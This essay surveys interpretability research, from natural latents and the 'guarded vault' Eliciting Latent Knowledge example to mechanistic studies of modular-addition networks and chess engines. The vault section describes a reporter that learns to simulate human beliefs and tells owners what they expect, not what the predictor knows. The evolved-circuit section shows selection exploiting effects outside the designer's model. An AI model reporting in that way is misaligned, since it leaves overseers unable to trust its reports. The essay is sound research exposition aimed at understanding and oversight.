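The natural abstraction hypothesis in AI safety is the view that the world itself leads different minds towards the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) formalize part of it in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latent is a function of the other's, so that anyone who knew the second agent's latent could in principle work out the first agent's.

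Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at some whole number of degrees, T. A cheap thermometer takes 800 readings, each with an independent, bell-shaped random error whose standard deviation is 2 degrees. Call the first 400 readings X₁ and the other 400 X₂. The temperature is a natural latent over these two batches if it meets two conditions. One is mediation:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid T) = P(X_1 \mid T)\,P(X_2 \mid T)$$

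Before we know the temperature, the first batch tells us a great deal about the second. Once we know it, the first batch tells us nothing more, because only the independent errors remain. The other condition is redundancy, which requires that each batch be enough to determine T by itself:

$$T = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Here each function averages the batch and rounds to the nearest degree. The average of 400 errors has a standard deviation of 2/√400 = 0.1 degrees. Rounding therefore gives the wrong temperature only when the average is off by at least five standard deviations, which happens less than once in a million batches, so redundancy holds almost exactly.

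Suppose a second agent, Bob, explains the readings without our concept of temperature. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's latent makes the two batches independent, it also determines T. For example, if Bob records only that the heating is on, the room could still be at 20, 21 or 22 degrees. If the first batch then averages 21.0, Bob can predict that the second will average about 21 as well, so the batches are still related. To make them independent, he must add something that determines which of the three temperatures is right. Both batches contain the information about T, so any latent that explains their agreement must contain it too.

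The converse also holds, so only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob can explain the readings by memorising the whole first batch, because the first batch then adds no information about the second. For our concept to be recoverable even from this Bob, it must be recoverable from the first batch alone. He could equally have memorised the second batch, so the concept must be recoverable from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

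Approximate versions work as well. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin of unknown bias and flip it in two runs of 1,000. The concept to recover is which side came up more often in the first run. The second run nearly always gives the same answer, and the average uncertainty it leaves is 0.058 bits, where a fair coin toss has 1 bit. For someone who knows only the coin's bias, the remaining uncertainty is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy:

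$$0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

Wentworth and Lorell also suggest, less formally, why many systems might arrive at natural latents without trying to communicate. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the parts of a system are related, which suits a predictor with limited capacity. It is also the largest piece of information that every part contains, which suits a system that must work when some of its inputs are missing or misleading. Training pushes neural networks both to summarize compactly and to tolerate bad inputs. As evidence, they mention signs that separately trained networks develop similar representations.

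The theorem requires the two agents to make the same predictions about the observations in question, but a system is most interesting to us where it can predict things that we can't. Natural latents also do not always exist. If each batch had only one reading, the temperature would still make the two readings independent, but neither reading would determine the temperature, and nothing else would meet both conditions exactly.

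The guarantee is also one-way. If our concept of temperature is natural, we can recover it from any latent that a machine uses to fully explain the same readings, but the machine's latent may include much more. We could be sure of translating the machine's concepts into ours only if its latents were natural and ours fully explained the observations. We often lack such an explanation, which is one reason for building the machine.

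The theorem also concerns agents that model their observations, not problem-solving as such, whereas AlphaZero needs to represent only what bears on winning. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples may apply to chess. When some parts of a process change quickly and others hardly at all, the slow part is often close to a natural latent between earlier and later states. A locked pawn centre is a bit like this, because it can persist for ten moves while the other pieces move around it. But they do not discuss games, and we can usually infer more about a later position from an earlier one than where the pawns are.

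### Reasons to expect unfamiliar concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer whose work shaped much of the early concern about AI, argued in 2008 that human minds occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion ways to specify a mind in a trillion bits, so any claim that all minds share some feature has that many chances to be false. This is a good reply to the claim that an intelligent system must think like us because it is intelligent. But like the count of possible goals in the theorem about power, it does not show which minds training would produce. Minsky offers reasons to think that training would reach only a small part of the space, as do Wentworth and Lorell.

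*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* usefully separates the question by type of concept. For things we perceive, such as dogs, a stronger system may find no better features to learn than the ones people already use. Nobody has needed to replace the concept of a dog, though physicists have replaced most of what the ancient Greeks thought about matter. People keep inventing better concepts in physics and mathematics, and a system that overtook us would presumably do the same. Other concepts are useful only for particular activities, as "pawn" is for chess, so a system working in fields that people have never explored would probably need concepts that nobody has had a reason to form.

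Some concepts may be useful only to a faster or larger mind. Suppose the outcome of a chess position depends on a weighted sum of 300 features, none of which matters much alone. A human player could understand every feature and check the arithmetic, but she would run out of time if she tried to compute the sum during a game. A program that computes the sum in a microsecond could use it as easily as she uses the concept "the king is exposed." Minsky's argument from economy also supports this, because if limits on time and memory shape a mind's ideas, a mind with different limits should have somewhat different ideas.

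Natural latents can also be too large for people to hold in mind, even when similar problems lead different systems to the same ones. In a version of the thermometer example with a 300-room building, each batch includes 400 readings from every room. Given the list of 300 temperatures, the batches are independent, and either batch determines the whole list, with an error somewhere in it only about once in 6,000 batches. The list is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and two quite different systems might both arrive at it for the reasons that Wentworth and Lorell give. A perfect translation would give a person 300 numbers, and she would probably look for a summary such as "the north side is cold". Whether a good summary exists depends on the building, and the theorem does not guarantee one.

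Cappelen and Dever describe how an unfamiliar concept might first appear. In one example, lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why, so researchers give an AI medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, traffic data and other information. The AI identifies a crucial factor and gives some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system as instances of it. The factor might be an undiscovered disease or a kind of cause that fits none of our categories. In a more extreme example, an AI that makes maps is free to redesign its own methods, and its maps eventually mix spatial, temporal and political relations so that nobody can recognise them as maps.

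Matti Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, thinks that these cases differ in kind. He compares the lifespan factor to "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word for things that are either green and observed before some future date, or blue and not observed before then. Grue is peculiar, but it is still a property, and we can say what would have it. The maps may have nothing that corresponds to a subject and a predicate. Cappelen and Dever also suggest that a language model's outputs might have contents that are neither true nor false. Eklund believes that languages so different in structure are possible, but points out that Cappelen and Dever do not ask whether they are possible.

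Grue-like concepts are the most likely of these to come from training. For instance, an agent in Turner's maze could form a single category for goal squares and red things. Such concepts are also the easiest to study, because we can collect examples and look for what the examples have in common.

When we have no matching concept, Cappelen and Dever propose "bridging". We might use a concept of ours that is similar, one that captures part of the content, as a description of a painting captures part of what the painting depicts, or one that does a similar job. "Ouch" and "I am in pain" differ in meaning, but someone who heard one as the other would still know that the speaker was hurt. The alternative is integration, in which we adopt the AI's concept as our own. We could name the new factor and stipulate that the name applies to whatever the AI sorts under it. That would let us talk about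 the factor and perhaps act on it, but someone who uses the name only by deferring to the machine does not yet understand it.

### The guarded vault

Even if a system had only concepts that we could understand, we would need a way to access them. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described this problem in a 2021 report and called it Eliciting Latent Knowledge.

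In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a proposed plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The owners approve plans whose predicted video ends with the diamond in its place. But a thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens, and the video would still show a diamond in its place. A good predictor may well represent the thief, the picture and the missing diamond in its activations, and the owners would want to know about them.

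They therefore train another network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People supply the answers in cases they can check, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs. At least two very different reporters would pass this test. A direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and reports what it contains. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. The two agree whenever the person would be right, but when a picture covers the lens, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

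Suppose the owners train a reporter on 10,000 questions. If the owners' answers are all correct, the human simulator and the direct translator both score perfectly, so training favours neither. If thieves fooled the owners in 50 of the cases, the human simulator still matches all 10,000 answers, while the direct translator answers those 50 correctly and is marked wrong. Careless labelling therefore makes training favour the wrong reporter. Hiring better experts to answer the questions reduces mistakes, but the reporter can then learn to simulate them.

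Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters, since modelling a person seems harder than looking up the position of a diamond. This works if the predictor represents the diamond in roughly the way we do. If it tracks atoms, or something stranger, a direct translator has more to translate and may be more complicated than a reporter that models a person. The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore matters a great deal. If the diamond's presence is a natural latent over observations that the predictor fully explains, then a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not show that it is short or that training would find it.

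The human simulator also shows that an interpretation can agree with people and still be wrong. Its answers match people's perfectly, which is what Davidson's charitable interpreter aims for, but they are useless in the one case where the owners need them.

The predictor in the vault thought experiment need not have learned from any human text. A system like AlphaZero has no model of people, so its reporter would have to build one from the labelled answers. A pretrained language model already has a detailed model of what people believe, which makes the human simulator easier to learn. It also has our words for diamonds and theft, which should make direct translation easier too. The thought experiment does not settle which effect is larger. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* raises the further worry that a reporter might translate correctly for some time, then suddenly fail when the system developed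 new concepts.

### What a successful translation would contain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a list of the concepts active in a system would not be enough to understand it. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete sentence about an earthquake would not show whether the system believes an earthquake has happened or has one as a goal. Chalmers therefore wants interpretability to recover "propositional attitudes", the philosophical term for states such as belief, desire or intention towards something that could be true or false. He uses the term loosely enough that even a thermostat has something like these attitudes, so the project can proceed without agreement about whether machines have minds.

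Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system, which would take the computational facts about an AI and list its attitudes as they changed. In his example, a chess player has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, forms the goal of making that move, and makes it. AlphaZero's developers could already print something close to the judgement, since a forecast of 0.6 on its scale from −1 to +1 amounts to an 80% chance of winning if we ignore draws. But they could not print why the move should win. Chalmers would therefore like the log to link each entry to the earlier ones that led to it, and to the mechanisms responsible.

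To know whether a log was right, we would need a theory of what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. Chalmers revisits David Lewis's 1974 puzzle of how to work out a man's beliefs, desires and meanings from a complete physical description of him. Nobody has such a description of a person, but developers have something close for a neural network. Chalmers explains that most theories of representation appeal to information, use or both. In the vault, a pattern of activations carries information about theft if it appears when the diamond has gone, including when the video looks normal. It passes the test of use if switching it on makes the system behave as though the diamond had gone. The owners could check both by staging thefts, but only the kinds they could think of.

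Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs. Researchers can train a probe for a belief-like state because they have a known fact to compare with the activations. They usually have no independent record of a system's goals, and Chalmers does not see an obvious way to extend the method without one. This gap is serious because the motives of such a system are among the things we most want to know.

Chalmers also allows for propositions that our language cannot express, for which a log might need new notation. But people could still fail to understand a log written entirely in plain English. AlphaZero searches 80,000 positions a second, or 4.8 million in a minute. If the log had one entry for each, a person reading one entry a second would need eight weeks without sleep to finish it. Chalmers suggests keeping only the most significant entries, which helps if a few of them account for the move.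 If the choice depended on a hundred thousand small judgements, every line of the log could be clear and correct, and a reader would still not know why the queen moved to f8.

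## Small networks whose learned methods have been worked out in full

Researchers have worked out the methods that some tiny trained networks use, and have checked their answers. This is much less than Chalmers's thought log, which would cover everything a large system believes and wants. The networks they study most often do one kind of arithmetic. These networks start from random weights and never see human text, so their methods don't come from the way people write about arithmetic. But they learn from being given the right answer to each problem, as in the toy example of gradient descent, rather than from reward.

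### Addition by angles

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this with 113 numbers instead of 12. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The network received the numbers 0 to 112 as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and training used 30% of them.

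A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too big. The network uses trigonometry. It first turns each number a into a point on a circle, at the angle wa, where

$$w = \frac{2\pi k}{p}.$$

Here p is the modulus (113) and k is a whole number called the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers go round the circle before returning to the start. The network stores the point as its two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for the other number, b.

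Next it combines the two points with identities that many people learn at school:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

This gives the point at the sum of the two angles. The wrapping takes care of itself, since a full turn leads back to the same place. Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

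A cosine is never more than 1, and this one reaches 1 only when c is the right answer.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, with k = 1. Seven numbers on a circle are about 51.4° apart, so 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. Their coordinates are (−0.901, 0.434) and (−0.223, −0.975). The identities turn these into (0.62, 0.78), which is the point at 51.4°, where the number 1 sits. The scores are cos(2π(8 − c)/7):

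| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The score peaks at c = 1, and 8 does leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the peak is much less clear, because the closest wrong answers score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five circles count equally, that answer's total is about 1.4, while the right answer's is 5.

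### Removing parts to test the explanation

Waves in a network's activations might be a by-product of a different method, so Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network to see which ones it depended on. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply. Deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise.

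They also tested their explanation of the last step, that the network computes its answer from ten directions in its activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Erasing them raised it from almost nothing to 5.27, worse than the roughly 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability. The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output with formulas made of sines and cosines, and accuracy didn't change.

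This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, which shows only that information is present. Knowing the method also let the researchers follow it as it formed. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on the others, as if it had memorised a table. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it quite suddenly became able to do the rest, a pattern known as grokking. Inside the network, the trigonometric method had taken shape gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes. The score on unseen pairs hardly moved during that time, so the test results alone would have given no warning.

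### The pizza method

The method Nanda and colleagues found became known as the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 but changed the attention, the part of a transformer that controls how much each input contributes to the next step. A network can use attention to multiply one input by another. The researchers fixed it so that both numbers always contributed equally. The altered network still put the numbers on circles and got every sum right, but apparently by a different method, which they called the Pizza.

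The Pizza method averages the two points, which gives the midpoint between them, somewhere inside the circle. In the example modulo 7, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction 205.7°. Doubling that gives 411.4°, or 51.4° after a full turn, which is the position of 1. The numbers 2 and 6 also add up to 1 modulo 7. Their midpoint is on the other side of the centre, at 25.7°, and doubling that gives 51.4° as well. Each answer therefore owns two opposite slices of the pizza, and the network only has to tell which slices the midpoint is in. The score becomes

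$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The distance is 1.00 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and 0.22 for 2 + 6, although all three sums have the same answer. The method is weak when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The network makes up for this by using several circles with different frequencies. With one circle left in place, the Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right. With three, it got 91.4%, and the Clock network got 100%.

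On each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the altered network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously. Networks switched from Pizza to Clock at a fairly sharp point, which came at a higher attention strength in wider networks. Both kinds of network answered perfectly, so a user would not see which method a network was using.

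Many of the networks used neither method in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed the test for circular arrangement. The test was strict, so some networks that failed may have had nearly circular arrangements. But in others the numbers lay along a line or a twisted curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left those for future study. Even for this task, therefore, researchers have explained only some of the methods that training produced.

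### Whether the Clock and the Pizza are one method

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both methods follow one plan, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. The network can't do exactly this with 113, because 113 is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. Instead, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates close together on its circle, and the groups for different frequencies overlap at the right answer. In Nanda and colleagues' network, frequency 14 barely separates the right answer from one that is off by 8, but frequency 35 rules out the wrong one.

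On this account, Clock and Pizza are like two programs that carry out the same search but store their data differently. In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that trained networks use the Clock at all. They took a Clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined what its neurons receive just after the attention step. If the model had already added the angles at that stage, the points should have lain on the rim of a circle, but they filled a disc, as in the Pizza. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs gave almost indistinguishable results.

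This would revise the middle of Nanda and colleagues' explanation, in which attention does part of the multiplying, but not the parts about the circles and the final scores. Removing frequencies had shown that the network depends on them, but could not show exactly how it combines them. Zhong and colleagues' explanation had a similar gap. By trying every possible input, they confirmed that one layer of the Pizza network doubles the angle, but they left open how it does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) took up that question.

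Not all other researchers have accepted the merger, and the two papers that propose it share their lead authors. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) still describes Clock and Pizza as distinct solutions. Researchers agree more about the circles, which *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls a robust regularity across studies, though Zhong and colleagues' count suggests that it depends on the design. Whether to count one method or two depends partly on how much detail to include. The shared plan is too coarse to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, because that depends on whether the network has trouble with opposite numbers.

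### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Modular addition is an unusually tidy problem, and an older experiment had a messier outcome. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an electronic circuit produced by artificial evolution. The circuit is not a neural network, but its evolution was closer to learning from reward than the arithmetic networks' training was, because only a score guided it.

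Thompson evolved a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using a chip whose cells can be rewired by software. He used a corner of 100 cells, whose settings fill 1,800 bits, and started with 50 random configurations. He loaded each one onto the real chip, played it both tones, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between them. Configurations with higher scores produced more offspring, with random mutations. The task was hard because the circuit had no clock to time the tones, and each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, about 100,000 times faster than the tones cycle. After about 4,100 generations, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

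To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed them at constant values and watched for any change. Fixing many of them made no difference, but fixing some cells that had no connected path to the output made the circuit worse. He suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Engineers treat a logic gate as a switch that is either on or off, but the evolved circuit relied on the transistors' physical behaviour between those states, so its complete wiring diagram did not explain how it worked.

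A neural network has no equivalent of a leak through the power supply because, apart from rounding, its weights and code completely determine its output. The experiment is still a warning that selection by score can favor anything that raises the score, including effects missing from the designer's description of the system.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network may have no tidy method to find, even when every number in it is available. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same picture in different ways. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws one image. Plotting the output of any neuron inside the network at every pixel also gives an image, so each step of the computation can be viewed as a picture.

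One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the site produced mutated offspring. Visitors had no overall target and followed whatever looked interesting. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers and made a copy with random weights. They trained the copy by gradient descent to reproduce the image, and the two skulls look identical.

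In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight opens the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. Most of the patterns inside the copy look nothing like a skull, and symmetry appears only at the final layer. Changing any of the copy's weights only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle a single regularity, and entangled because features that should vary independently interfere with each other.

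To check whether the copy only looks disordered when examined one neuron at a time, the researchers tried other combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once in random directions. The disorder remained. They call the work a position paper in a toy domain and do not claim that gradient descent must always have this effect. The arithmetic networks are good evidence that it need not, since gradient descent gave them a compact method that works for every pair of numbers.

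The comparison also changes two things at once, because Picbreeder both lacked a fixed target and had people choosing at every step. Lehman and Stanley, two of the same researchers, explain in a follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), that the site favours networks in which small changes produce variations that people find compelling. So it is not very surprising that the parts of the skull network match things people notice about faces. A system trained only to get right answers would have no such influence on its internal structure.

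For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely partly on behaviour. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly totalled a list of pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. This is consistent with the model having separate machinery for what should be one skill, but six trials of an old model are weak evidence, and newer models rarely make such obvious mistakes. Even perfect answers would not rule out a fractured internal structure, as the skull example shows.

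Fracture may also make it harder to predict how further training will change a network. Lehman and Stanley built a network by hand for the function |x|, whose graph is a V, so that one weight sets the slope of both arms. They then trained it repeatedly towards a slightly different slope and back, using only positive inputs. The left arm, which covers the negative inputs, kept its shape much better than in networks that had learned the function from scratch. If the new slope was too different, the hand-built network broke as well. Training a fractured system further on one kind of problem could likewise disturb its behaviour on others, in ways that nobody could foresee from the method it seemed to be using.

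### The labour of a full explanation

The network adds by rotating points on five circles. People don't add this way, but a reader with some trigonometry can follow the method and check it by hand, so a method can be quite foreign to us and still be fully understandable. However, the arithmetic network was about the easiest case possible. Its layer sizes imply roughly 230,000 weights, while the language model that Morris and colleagues froze has more than 30,000 times as many. Researchers could test the arithmetic network on every possible input, which they can't do with a language model, where addition is one skill among thousands. Even for this network, Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a great deal of manual effort, and they think larger models will need automated methods.

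Three years later, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) still addressed the question of how a two-layer network turns points on a circle into exact answers. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a layer, or letting the network learn its own representation of the inputs, reduces the number of frequencies from about half the modulus to a handful. They do not know why, and they acknowledge that the network may be learning something everyone has missed.

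The researchers recognised the waves because textbooks already contained the tools for finding them and the identities that connect them. If the network had used mathematics that nobody had yet invented, they might have found no pattern they knew how to look for, even with the same complete access to its weights.

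## Game-playing systems, and whether people can learn what they discovered

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals at Go, a game in which players surround territory with stones. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone where professional teaching advised against it. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives move 37 as a prominent example of machine knowledge that people did not have.

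AlphaGo learned partly from human games, so it is not a pure example of what problem-solving produces. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games, and then had it improve by self-play. AlphaGo could therefore estimate how likely a person was to choose a particular move. It estimated the chance for move 37 at about one in 10,000, but played it anyway. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, is a purer example.

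### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used probes to test whether AlphaZero had learned chess in terms that human players would recognise. They computed the values of many chess concepts in positions from 100,000 human games. Some of the concepts came from the chess program Stockfish 8, whose programmers had written formulas for things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The team wrote 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained a separate probe for each concept at every stage of the network, and repeated this for versions of AlphaZero saved during a million training steps.

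A probe can succeed just because a concept is easy to compute from the board, even if the network has contributed nothing. To check for this, the team also trained probes on the raw board and on the network with its initial random weights. Many concepts were hard to read from either but much easier to read from the trained network, so AlphaZero had developed them through self-play.

AlphaZero also learned some of these concepts in an order a chess teacher would recognize. McGrath and colleagues fitted a simple formula that predicted AlphaZero's forecast of the result from the concepts, to see which ones influenced it. Material, the value of the pieces each side has left, mattered by training step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter only after step 8,000, and did not matter much until about step 32,000. By step 128,000, the formula's weights for the pieces had settled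 near the values in beginners' books.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion on the team, studied games between versions saved at different points in training before he saw the other results. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 of its games against the version from step 16,000, which he thought had only a crude grasp of material. It won just one of 100 games against the version from step 64,000, and he thought the main difference was in king safety. His assessment agrees well with the probe results.

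The probes could detect most concepts by the halfway point of the network, but their accuracy then levelled off or fell, so the later layers were either choosing a move or computing something that was not on the list of concepts. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activations also matched Stockfish's formula for threats less closely. McGrath and colleagues tried a method that breaks activations into recurring patterns without a list of concepts, but most of the patterns it found in later layers remain unexplained.

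*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in another strong chess network. Its methods detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deep ones. The paper calls the deeper representations "alien", which may be right. The decline could also occur because a network that has finished describing the board and is comparing moves might no longer need "control of the centre" in a form that a simple probe can read.

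Some mismatches have ordinary explanations. A probe's worst errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score included 12 positions that it rated too highly for White, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured during an exchange of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suspect that this happens because the two programs divide the work differently between search and evaluation. Stockfish searches further when an exchange is under way, so its scoring formula doesn't need to account for what happens next. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to account for the rest.

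At the start of training, AlphaZero gave all 20 possible first moves in chess about the same probability, and it later narrowed them down. In contrast, almost everyone in the earliest recorded human games moved the king's pawn forward two squares, and players broadened their choice over the following centuries. The team also trained AlphaZero four times from different random weights. In one famous opening, two of the four networks gave about 90% of the probability to one defence, and the other two gave nearly as much to another. Many experts consider the two defences equally good, so some of AlphaZero's apparent preferences are due to chance differences between training runs.

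### Reading a plan before the first move

Kramnik could recognise a grasp of king safety from the games, but it is harder to tell from a move whether the network planned it. A network might play well without looking ahead, because it has learned thousands of habits such as attacking two pieces at once with a knight. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for planning in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns by self-play as AlphaZero does. They studied its network without the search procedure. The network processes a position once and gives each legal move a probability.

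In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Leela's network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. If the network is looking ahead, the activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, although nothing will happen on h4 for two turns.

To find out, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position, such as one with an extra piece, where the original solution was less attractive. Then they copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If this made Leela less likely to choose the right move, that square had held information the choice depended on. At the tenth layer, patching the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect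 equivalent to reducing a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most sensitive remaining square had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

A single number in the network, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, often carried this information back from the second landing square to the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. A probe could read the player's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

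Jenner and colleagues got these results from 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000 because Leela solved them and a weaker network did not. The results therefore show that Leela sometimes looks ahead, but not that it usually does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and that it considers more than one line of play. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

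Plans are easier to see in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game by RL, with no search procedure and no built-in model of what its moves would do. They trained a probe to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction.

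When Bush and colleagues drew these predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets. While the agent was computing its next move, the routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a short route that turned out to be blocked with a longer one. The researchers could steer the agent to carry out a different plan by changing the activations that held the original one.

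In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced part of this process in the weights of a Sokoban network. Certain groups of activations represent future moves, and the weights between them extend a route from one square to the next. An obstacle produces a negative value that travels back along the route and erases its last few steps so that another route can replace it, which a programmer would recognise as a form of backtracking.

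Training by reward alone can produce a plan that people can read, and even edit, before the agent acts on it. It helped that the researchers guessed correctly what a Sokoban plan would consist of, and that the network's activations were laid out in the same grid as the board, a correspondence that most problems lack.

### Solutions that Leela finds and then rejects

People who can read a network's plan may still fail to predict what it will do. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports thousands of positions where such a prediction would have been wrong. The researchers adapted the logit lens, which applies a network's final output stage to activations from an earlier layer to show what the network would have answered if it had stopped there. In many chess puzzles, Leela's network had the right move at an intermediate layer but a worse one at the final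 layer.

Sandmann and colleagues chose puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues did, and found 8,648 of these "forgotten" solutions, compared with 23,601 that remained in the output. Nearly half of the forgotten solutions led to checkmate. Look-ahead was working in these positions too, since patching showed that the squares of future moves mattered, and a probe could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy.

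In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involved giving up material, and in 68% Leela instead chose a quiet move that neither captured anything nor gave check. Using Stockfish's formulas for king safety and threats, the researchers found that the network's late layers shifted towards safer play. They then adjusted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. After this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Its caution sometimes helps, however. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment let Leela solve 519 that it had failed before, but it also failed 129 that it had previously solved.

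Leela learns to imitate the results of its own search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the right move, so training on these positions would not have taught Leela to be cautious in them. Such positions most likely never came up in training, and a preference that works well in ordinary games carried over to them, much as the CoinRun agents kept running to the end of the level.

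An engineer could have found Leela's look-ahead, confirmed that it influenced the output, and still predicted the wrong move in every one of these 8,648 puzzles. To do better, she would also have needed to know about Leela's caution and how strong it was. Sandmann and colleagues can reduce this caution, but they have not worked out how the network implements it.

### Blind spots in Go programs

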